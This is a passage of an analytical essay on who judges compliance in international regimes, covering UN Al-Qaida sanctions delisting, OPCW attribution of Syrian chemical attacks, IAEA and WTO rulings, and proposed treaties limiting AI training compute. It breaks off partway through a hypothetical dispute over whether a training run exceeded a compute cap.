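The Ombudsperson cannot order a state to hand over evidence. Much of it is classified, and by September 2024 only 22 agreements or arrangements for sharing such material were in place, plus one for a particular case. In the two cases completed that summer, seven states had not replied to the office. Malanjum (2024) wrote in *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that some of the states that proposed listings took a "hands-off" approach, opposing a removal while giving little information to justify the listing.

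He treated a state's silence as a weakness in its case. He wrote that a lack of information could not by default count against a petitioner, and might mean that no evidence for keeping the listing existed. This rule is sensible, and unusual among sanctions committees. But if a state refuses to share good intelligence, a dangerous person may go free of sanctions, though the state could have prevented that by talking to the Ombudsperson.

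Unlike the committee, petitioners see only a redacted copy of the report. They have received one since 2021, and the Council wrote this practice into resolution 2734 in June 2024. The public does not see the report at all. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports when the petitioner wins, but admitted that states might then supply even less information.

The office is also less independent than its title suggests. The UN employs the Ombudsperson as a consultant, managed by the political affairs department, whose staff also serve the committee. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) complained to the members about this arrangement, which can cause minor practical problems. Malanjum could not get the UN travel document that his staff carried, and border officials often did not recognise his certificate, so the Secretariat gave him a second paper confirming that he worked there.

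The Ombudsperson, who recommends removals, asked for a different legal status that would let him run the office himself. The committee had considered the same idea in 2016 and failed to reach consensus. A single member can no longer stop a removal in the committee, but one was able to stop this reform, which would have made the Ombudsperson's position more secure.

Vacancies are another weakness, because the office has no deputy. It had completed 74 cases by 7 February 2018, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018), and no more by that August. There had been no Ombudsperson for most of those months, and the office issued an "update" in place of its usual report. After the Council renewed the mandate to 17 June 2027, Secretary-General Guterres reappointed Malanjum until 13 February 2027, the longest the UN's rules allowed. Even a full term would have left the office empty for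 the last four months of its mandate unless a successor was ready.

### Ahmed al-Sharaa and the Council vote

The other way to bypass the committee is to ask the Council to remove a name itself. On 6 November 2025, the Council adopted Resolution 2799, which removed Ahmed al-Sharaa, the interim president of Syria, and his interior minister, Anas Khattab. The committee had listed al-Sharaa in July 2013 as the leader of the Al-Nusrah Front, an Al-Qaida affiliate. The group later became Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

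The United States could have asked the committee to remove both men, but China had reason to object. The Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, which the committee has listed and China regards as terrorist, had fighters in Syria, and some foreign fighters had reportedly joined the new army. An application to the Ombudsperson would have avoided China's objection but could easily have taken a year, and Sharaa was due at the White House on 10 November.

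The permanent members began discussing a resolution in the summer, and the United States sent a draft to the whole Council on 9 October. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), the early drafts would have exempted certain payments from the asset freeze, including payments solely for Syria's reconstruction. They would also have exempted help with clearing explosives and destroying unsecured weapons from the arms embargo.

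Most members accepted these carve-outs in principle but disliked the wording. Some feared the wording would make Syria itself look like a target of the sanctions, which apply only to listed people and groups. Others worried about diversion and oversight. The United States revised the text, received more comments, and cut both carve-outs and much of the preamble. On 4 November it circulated the shorter draft under a silence procedure, the Council's informal version of the no-objection procedure, and China objected the next day.

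The United States dropped the carve-outs after several members objected to them, and the approaching White House visit gave it a reason to stop negotiating over them. Nobody reported that China or Russia had threatened a veto, but a shorter text did give a permanent member less to oppose. Russia had wanted a brief resolution from the start, and its ambassador told the Council that economic aid to Syria needed no special decision.

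China wanted stronger language on foreign fighters, and it wanted the removals to last for a fixed period, after which the Council could review them. The United States added some language on fighters but not the time limit. If the removals had been set to lapse without a new resolution, any permanent member could have put Sharaa back under sanctions by vetoing the renewal. The adopted resolution has no end date, so putting him back on the list would require consensus in the committee or a new resolution, and the United States could block either.

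The Council adopted the text by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused the United States of forcing a vote "to serve its own political agenda", according to the UN Security Council's *10036th meeting* (2025). To stop the resolution, China would have had to cast the only vote against a new government that every other member, including Russia, wanted to help. China made a similar calculation in 2019, when the United States threatened a vote on Azhar.

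Because of the cuts, HTS stayed on the list as an alias of the Al-Nusrah Front, and the resolution did not explicitly protect companies that paid for reconstruction and feared that some of the money would reach a listed group. Britain had wanted the text to state that the Syrian government was not under UN sanctions. The United States left that out, so the British ambassador said it in his speech instead. A cautious bank may find a speech less reassuring than a clause in a resolution.

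The vote also left open whether Sharaa still had links to Al-Qaida. None of the eight members that spoke examined whether he met the criteria for listing. The American ambassador fairly described the resolution as a "strong political signal". Chekkouri spent 14 months in a process designed to test the evidence about him, while Sharaa came off the list four weeks after the full Council received a draft. The Council route was open to Sharaa because he ran a country and a permanent member wanted to work with him. Few of the 250 others on the list are in either position.

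## Who used chemical weapons in Syria: findings moved from the Council to a majority vote

When the Council took Ahmed al-Sharaa off the Al-Qaida list in 2025, it decided on a response without examining the facts. Ten years earlier, it had instead appointed investigators to find out who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, and left the response for later. Russia ended that investigation in 2017, and other governments moved the work to a treaty organisation in which no state has a veto.

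The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a stockpile for destruction. Reports of chemical attacks continued, so the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission. The mission could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to say who had used them.

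### The Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017

The Council filled that gap in August 2015 by creating the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, with Russian and American support. Its task was to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible" wherever the fact-finding mission had found that chemical use was at least likely.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism examined nine cases from 2014 and 2015. By its *Fourth report* (2016), it had attributed three attacks to Syrian military helicopters and one, with sulfur mustard, to ISIL. It left the other five cases unresolved. In one of these, at Kafr Zeita in April 2014, the investigators knew that Syrian forces had bombed the area that day. But somebody had removed the remains of the device, and the investigators would not guess whether it had held a toxic chemical. This restraint makes their other findings more credible.

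Syria had told the investigators that no flight plans existed for the operations in question. In October 2016, in comments on their work, it mentioned that a Syrian committee had reviewed the flight plans. The investigators asked which units had supplied the plans, but had received no answer when they finished the report.

The findings led to no penalty. In February 2017 nine Council members voted for a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions on people and entities linked to the attacks and created a new committee and expert panel, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to UN News' *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons* (2017).

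The Council also had to renew the investigators' mandate every year. A late renewal in 2016 had stopped their work for months, and many experienced staff had left. On 24 October 2017, the United States therefore proposed an early renewal, two days before the investigators' next report was due. Russia wanted to read the report first. It lost a vote to adjourn the meeting and then vetoed the renewal, which had 11 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Nebenzia said Russia would accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence" of guilt.

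Reviewing investigators' work before extending their mandate is normally sensible, but Britain objected to making this extension depend on such a review because a permanent member could then end the investigation if it disliked the result.

In the report, the investigators held Syria responsible for a sarin attack that killed about 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Their leader, Edmond Mulet, explained the evidence to the Council on 7 November, in a meeting summarised in the United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*. Syrian aircraft had been close to the town at the time, and the crater had most likely come from a bomb dropped at high speed. Chemical markers indicated that the sarin was very likely made with a precursor from Syria's stockpile. The investigators had considered eight scenarios, including a staged attack. They could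 not identify the type of plane or confirm which base it had left.

Russia replied that the investigators had worked remotely, ignored the chain of custody and relied on groups such as the White Helmets, rescue workers in opposition areas. It also called phrases such as "most likely" unacceptable. Syria's representative had counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely".

Mulet said that Khan Shaykhun was too dangerous to visit. His team had gone to the Shayrat air base but had taken no samples, because the base covered about ten square kilometres and nobody had told them where to look. That was reasonable, but even a search that found nothing would have taken little effort and removed one of Russia's better complaints.

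Some states that were not Syria's allies also had doubts about the report. Ethiopia noted that, according to the report itself, the sarin needed more study, and Kazakhstan thought the times victims reached hospital did not fit the time of the attack. Both still wanted the investigation to continue. Russia said it did too, with changes, but the alternative text it backed won only four votes on 16 November. Russia vetoed another American draft that had 11 votes the same day, and on 17 November it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the investigation by 30 days, according to Sanders-Zakre in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Concerns about method do not easily explain the last veto, since the extra month was meant for more talks about the investigation's future.

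### The vote of June 2018

In spring 2018, a third of the OPCW's members (65 states) asked for a special session of its Conference of the States Parties. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) attributes this request to the end of the Council's investigation. Each member has one vote in the Conference, which tries to reach consensus first but can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting if that fails.

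On 27 June the Conference adopted a British draft by 82 votes to 24. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, recorded 26 abstentions, which do not count towards the total. The 82 states made up 77 per cent of those voting for or against, but only 42 per cent of the full membership. If abstentions had counted, the share in favour would have been 62 per cent and the draft would have failed.

Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela each proposed an amendment, and none won more than 23 votes, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Russia, China and Syria voted against the British draft, but so did India, South Africa and the Philippines.

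The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), instructs OPCW staff to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. They may investigate attacks that the fact-finding mission has confirmed or judged likely, and cases on which the earlier investigators did not report. They send their reports to the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 states, and to the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration". Neither has to approve a report before the staff publish it.

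Russia "categorically" rejected the decision. In *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), published by its embassy in Nepal, Russia said the OPCW had no right to judge the work of investigators it had not appointed. The Conference had condemned the attacks those investigators attributed to Syria, although the Security Council had never passed a resolution on their findings.

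Russia's larger objection was that the decision exceeded the treaty. It argued that the Convention lets the staff verify declarations and investigate alleged use, but not assign blame, which was the Security Council's role, and that states could add that power only by amending the Convention. An amendment fails if one member votes against it, so Russia's reading would have given it back the power to block.

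Supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets the Conference decide any matter within the scope of the Convention and review compliance. They also pointed to the Convention's annex on verification, which already requires inspectors to report any information they come across that might identify the origin of a chemical weapon. The British draft used similar language about "information potentially relevant to the origin". Supporters seem to have the better reading, but not by a wide margin, because the annex covers passing on evidence found during an inspection, which is a narrower task than setting up a team to look for culprits.

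The new power is also limited to Syria. In November 2025 Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told members that a general authority to identify perpetrators had been "out of the question" in 2018. Member states would have to decide case by case whether to set up a team for an attack elsewhere. The OPCW can help a government investigate an attack on its own territory, but only if that government asks.

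### Five reports and a suspension

Arias created the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. It names those it has "reasonable grounds" to believe were responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The OPCW (2026) says in the team's latest report that the team is not a court and cannot make "final findings of non-compliance". The team establishes the facts, and the member states decide whether those facts amount to a breach and what to do about it.

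| Report | Attack | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Syrian air force: sarin twice, chlorine once |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force: chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force: chlorine |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | ISIL: sulfur mustard |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force: chlorine |

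No government could place a hold on any of these reports. The accused government did not have to agree to the text, whereas Russia in effect had to agree to the North Korea panel's report in 2018. The public versions do leave out some details, such as the name of the colonel who commanded the unit responsible, which the OPCW blacked out in the 2026 report.

The Ltamenah report led to the only penalty. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* by Abdulghany, head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and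 hold office.

The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. Quinn and Masterson (2021) noted in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that the OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights.

The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights four years after the attacks, a mild penalty that still let Syria attend meetings and submit papers. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension "largely symbolic". The OPCW cannot expel a member, but it can recommend collective measures or refer a grave case to the UN. Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* describes further sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. Governments that wanted to punish Syria had to use their own sanctions.

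It is also unclear whether the prospect of a public finding deters anyone, because all five reports concern attacks from before the June 2018 vote.

### The dispute over Douma

The Douma case has caused the most trouble for the OPCW. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week after the attack, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. If the inspectors had found no chemical attack, they would have embarrassed three of the organisation's most powerful members.

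In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical in Douma, probably chlorine. Two inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed, and internal papers setting out their views were leaked. Ian Henderson, an engineer, argued that someone had more likely placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, complained that managers had rewritten an interim report and removed doubts about whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms.

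The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, that Henderson had played only a minor part and that Whelan had left before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias added that the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. But the inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality, so it did not settle the engineering or toxicology questions.

In January 2023, after commissioning new analyses from outside specialists, the attribution team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people. It also examined the theory that someone had staged the scene and found no concrete evidence for it. This answer was much more persuasive than the first because it dealt with the physical evidence.

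Critics pointed out that the team belonged to the organisation whose earlier work they were disputing, and that it had not been able to investigate in Syria. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, was among those who urged the OPCW to hear the dissenting inspectors openly. That would have been wise, since its case looks strong enough to withstand the scrutiny. Still, anyone can compare the published report with the leaked papers, which was not possible with the Libya panel's interim report of 2020.

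### After Assad

After Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024, al-Sharaa's government gave the team full access to the country for the first time. The team's 2026 report on the Kafr Zeita attack draws on more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. The OPCW had kept the gas cylinder from the attack since April 2017. Specialists looked for traces of chlorine exposure in its paint and brass valve, and used the chemical data to assess whether someone could have staged the attack. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder about 300 metres from a hospital and that the gas had injured 35 named people.

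The details resemble the team's account of Douma: both involve yellow cylinders and the same type of helicopter. These similarities make the Douma finding more plausible but do not prove it. The new government fought Assad and has an interest in a verdict against him, but it could not have tampered with a cylinder that the OPCW already held.

New discoveries also support the Conference's 2018 conclusion that if Syria had used sarin in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed its whole stockpile. In June 2026 the new government added undeclared munitions, materials and storage sites to Syria's declaration. OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs that August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). On 26 November the Syrian state news agency reported the destruction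 of a first chemical missile (Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The bombs and the missile show that the old declaration was false, but they do not show who carried out any particular attack.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors, according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). Syria had not yet done everything the Executive Council had asked for, which was the condition set in 2021. Abdulghany writes that 19 of the 26 issues raised by the OPCW's staff were still open ten days before the decision. In November 2025, the Conference had made early restoration possible by letting the Executive Council decide in light of "any progress made". It added that this set no precedent, as the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab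 Republic* (2025) records.

This was lenient, but the members did not have to change the findings. Syria got its vote back in 2026, and all five reports stood as published. In 2019, by contrast, the proposers cut the Pulwama bombing out of their text to get Azhar listed.

### Iran's nuclear safeguards and trade rulings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also lets a majority of states decide whether another state has broken the rules. On 12 June 2025 its 35-member board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, which require it to account for its nuclear material. Russia and China voted against but had no veto. The board acted on reports from the agency's inspectors, who had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites and received no credible explanation.

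Israel attacked Iran the next day. Within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, so the inspectors had less access than before the vote. The bombing was probably a bigger cause than the resolution, but a finding of breach can also give a government a reason to stop cooperating.

The IAEA's board cannot impose sanctions that bind every state. After it made a similar finding against Iran in 2005, the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on sanctions in December 2006. They never agreed on sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria. In 2025 the old sanctions on Iran returned only through the snapback clause, which Russia and China could not veto.

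When a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel finds that a government has broken trade rules, its report becomes binding unless all the members, including the government that won, agree to reject it. The Ombudsperson's recommendations for removal from the Al-Qaida list work in a similar way. But the losing side at the WTO can appeal first, and the members appoint the appeal judges by ordinary consensus.

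From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, complaining that its judges had exceeded the powers members gave them. Russia made much the same complaint about the OPCW. By December 2019 the Appellate Body had fewer than the three judges it needed to hear a case. A government that lost before a panel could then stop the members from adopting the ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up their own arbitration for appeals, but it applies only between governments that have joined, and the United States stayed out.

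## Who would judge compliance under proposed AI agreements

The OPCW's members and the IAEA's board find states in breach under treaties that governments negotiated decades ago. Governments have not yet negotiated an agreement to limit advanced AI, so the detailed proposals come from researchers. Those proposals cover computer chips, training limits and inspections at length but are much vaguer about who would declare that a state had broken the rules.

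The two fullest drafts, both from 2025, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the later draft, building such a system with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Both drafts limit the computation used to train an AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. States could not allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would need approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

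### A council of 15 and a council of two

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would create an international agency run by a 15-member executive council. Five seats would be reserved for the Security Council's permanent members and the other ten would be filled by election for two-year terms, so the council would have the same mix of permanent and elected members as a sanctions committee.

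Each member of the council would have one vote, and none would have a veto. According to the book site's *Article IV*, dismissing the agency's head or exempting an activity from the training limits would take two-thirds of the votes. "All other decisions require a majority", which would include finding a state in breach. If all 15 members voted, eight could find the United States or China in breach. The draft does not specify whether a finding needs a majority of the whole council or only of those voting. If it needs only a majority of those voting, six votes could be enough, because the council could meet with ten members present.

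The agency would also have a conference of all its member states, which would "consider compliance matters reported by the Executive Council". Each state would have one vote there, but the draft does not specify the majority needed for a decision or whether the conference could overturn the council's finding.

That November, MIRI published a version with a much smaller council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) made the United States and China the council's only initial members, though the two could admit others. Under this draft, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members".

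Both drafts set out the same steps for handling a suspected breach. A state with a concern notifies the accused state, the council and the head of the technical staff. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council can have the technical staff collect documents and hold closed sessions, or order a "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours. If the council then "determines there was a violation", it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other states act against the programme themselves.

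| Question | Draft for the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the facts? | Governments' intelligence services, whistleblowers and the agency's inspectors | Intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspectors, plus separate American and Chinese verification efforts |
| Who declares a breach? | A council of 15 states | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| By what majority? | A simple majority | Unclear; "proactive" decisions need consensus |
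| Must the council publish its finding? | The dispute article does not require it | The dispute article does not require it |
| Does the accused state vote? | Yes, if it has a seat | Yes, if it has a seat |
| Does the Security Council have a role? | The executive council may refer its recommendations there | The executive council may refer its recommendations there |

The November draft does not define "proactive". If finding a breach counts as a proactive decision, the United States and China would each have to agree to any finding against itself. Otherwise, the draft has no rule for deciding whether a party has breached the agreement.

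Majority voting would not fix this in a two-member council, because a majority would still require both states. Barring the accused from the decision would leave its accuser to decide alone. The council needs either an outside judge or more member states before it can have a rule that favours neither side.

Scher and colleagues defend a small council by arguing that no AI agreement could work without both the United States and China, that decision-making should reflect this, and that fewer members could change the rules faster as the technology changes. They also expect each government to check on the other through its own intelligence services, with access to everything the technical staff collect. A joint finding might then matter fairly little to the two governments, but it would matter more to the other parties, which would have to decide whom to believe without seeing most of the evidence.

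### What happens when the members disagree

Requiring consensus would have opposite effects in different parts of the November draft. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. "Either may withhold approval", so a disagreement stops the run. But a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so a disagreement there stops the inspection. Council members could also veto the technical staff's decisions, which apparently include orders to pause a run that starts to look dangerous.

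MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not copy the Convention's decision rule. Under Article IX, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. In both MIRI drafts, the council must approve the inspection first, and the accused can vote on it.

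Other parts of the November draft would make a breach easier to establish. The draft defines how to count FLOP when chips use different number formats, so governments would be less likely to repeat the argument over tons and barrels that held up the North Korea committee. It also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. The accuser would still have to show that the training took place and how large it was, which in a secret data centre could be as hard as measuring the cargo of a smuggler's tanker.

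### Acting without a finding

Under the November draft, states could act without waiting for the council. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" by any party with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Each government would judge the evidence for itself. The draft treats force as a last resort and lists steps to try first unless time is short, including sanctions and an "appeal to the UN Security Council for action".

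The executive council would review each attack afterwards and could penalise a state that acted without good reason. But it would presumably use the same unclear decision rule, so it might be unable to penalise the United States or China unless that state agreed that its own attack was unjustified. The attacking state would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. The draft does not give the attacked state a similar right of reply.

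One government could therefore decide alone to destroy a building that inspectors could enter only if two governments agreed. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that saying so in the text strengthens deterrence. They are probably right that no text could stop a frightened major power from acting. Under another clause, the other parties agree not to regard a measured Protective Action as provocative or to retaliate. That is harder to believe, because a government that denied the accusation would hardly feel bound by the clause.

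A less violent way to respond without a joint finding is through controls built into the chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals under which governments would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. The November draft mentions a similar option, chips that work only while several countries keep renewing their approval. The accused could not block such a response, but a government could also withhold its key for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade dispute. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes in his analysis that it won't exist.

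### Unclear results in research on verification

Much of the recent technical work asks how one country could check another's AI training, and some of it deals directly with disputed results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers what to do with evidence that is suggestive but inconclusive, such as a whistleblower's account or a test anomaly that might have an innocent explanation. It recommends two steps:

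1. Investigate the suspicious organisation or site more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips, computing work or staff.
2. If that is not enough, use methods more intrusive than the agreement normally allows, such as tests that reveal more about what the chips are doing.

The closer look would reduce the doubt whether or not it turned up clearer evidence. The North Korea committee had no such agreed next step in the dispute over oil imports. But the paper's example of a more intrusive test depends on the accused state's cooperation. If that state refused, the others would have to decide how much to treat the refusal as evidence of a violation.

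Other papers do not analyse this question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers verification but not enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three parts of an AI agreement, including an institution for enforcing the rules, "resolving disputes, and penalizing violations", but analyses only the technical part. This is a normal division of labour, but far more has been published on tracking chips than on what a council should do when its members disagree about what the results show.

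Two proposals from November 2026 focus on institutions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Audits would help establish the facts, but someone would still have to decide whether they amounted to a breach by a state.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for reviews of how well countries comply, with violations counting against their international reputation, and for "efficient, impartial, and enforceable" ways to resolve disputes. Its outline of these procedures names models but no voting rule. For compliance, it cites the IAEA and the WTO's trade policy reviews. For disputes, it cites WTO dispute settlement and the York-Antwerp Rules, which shipowners and cargo owners use to share losses at sea.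 The choice of model matters because the IAEA's board has to vote to find a breach, while a WTO panel's ruling normally takes effect by default.

### Proposals from 2023

The idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA predates these drafts. Guterres expressed support for one in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) cites his support and offers a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It notes that few people had tried to write a concrete text.

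*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would certify countries, instead of companies, if their regulation of AI met international standards. Other states could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries specialised chips. The certifying body would judge compliance, and each government would apply the penalty through its own trade laws, so the Security Council would not have to agree on sanctions. A country could lose its certificate without anyone having to prove that it had a particular secret project. But the scheme would depend on large economies being willing to restrict trade with each other.

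### Official bodies and the Manchester Compact

No official body can yet find a state in breach of a limit on AI training, because governments have not agreed on one. The UN's main new institution is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. Its 40 members present their work to a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

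The scientific panel's mandate is to assess existing research in one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025), which is a different job from a sanctions panel's. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (IPS, 2026). The panel could help governments agree on which kinds of training are dangerous, but its mandate does not include judging whether a particular country has carried out such training.

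The Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and discussed the subject again in 2024 and 2025. These debates did not lead to an AI committee or a panel of experts. The Council could create both by resolution if it decided that an AI programme threatened international peace, but any permanent member could veto the resolution.

In September 2026, technology executives urged the UN to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and world leaders meeting there called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

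Outside the UN, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

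The convention comes closest to having an official judge. A body of the ratifying states assesses how they carry it out and "issues findings and recommendations to support compliance", according to the OECD. But these findings concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the convention has no rules aimed specifically at the most capable general-purpose models. It also has a procedure for disputes over its meaning but sets out no particular sanctions for a government that fails to comply, as Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* points out.

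The newest government plan is Britain's. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that "developers are managing those risks". The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

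This plan provides for checks only on companies. The announcement does not name a body to judge a government that shields its companies from the checks or runs a dangerous project itself. The plan is an early outline, and Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, so a later text could name such a body. But the G20 adopts its declarations by consensus, so any member opposed to the idea could block it.

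### Whether major powers would accept a judge

Both the United States and Russia have used the Security Council's AI debates to express doubts about international control. In July 2023 the Russian envoy Dmitry Polyansky questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the support of the United States and China.

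Finke doubts that an agreement could firmly bind such countries. He mentions referral to the Security Council as one possible consequence of a violation, but expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. If he is right, publishing a finding could do more than calling for sanctions, so it is odd that MIRI's dispute articles do not require publication.

Finke also considers a council of experts that would decide when AI had become safe enough to relax the limits. He warns that governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts, see the council as a limit on their sovereignty, and be less willing to join. A council that judged breaches would probably meet more resistance, because it would be accusing particular governments.

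Finke notes that fear of nuclear war led states to accept IAEA inspections they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive, and a similar fear of AI could make them equally flexible. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own sites to open. This makes the precedent less encouraging for an AI agreement, which would have to start with the countries furthest ahead in AI.

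An earlier American plan did try to bind the strongest states. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with no veto over punishment for violations. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed.

Still, the permanent members have sometimes joined treaties that allow others to outvote them. All five belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Russia rejected the result when it lost the 2018 vote on Syria.

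## A disputed AI finding taken through a consensus committee

A hypothetical agreement limits any AI training run to 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the upper limit in MIRI's two drafts. It leaves disputes to a committee that works like the 1267 Committee. The hypothetical committee has a panel of experts that carries out inspections.

In April 2027 the experts visit a data centre in a country that sits on the committee. From delivery records, power use and what they see on site, they infer that 30,000 AI chips spent 90 days, from 1 January to 31 March, on one training run. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A site this large is hard to hide because, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s.

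At peak speed the chips would have performed 2.33 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the cap. But chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation, and the experts can only estimate it, at 30 to 50 per cent. The run therefore used between 7.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It broke the cap if utilisation was above 42.9 per cent.

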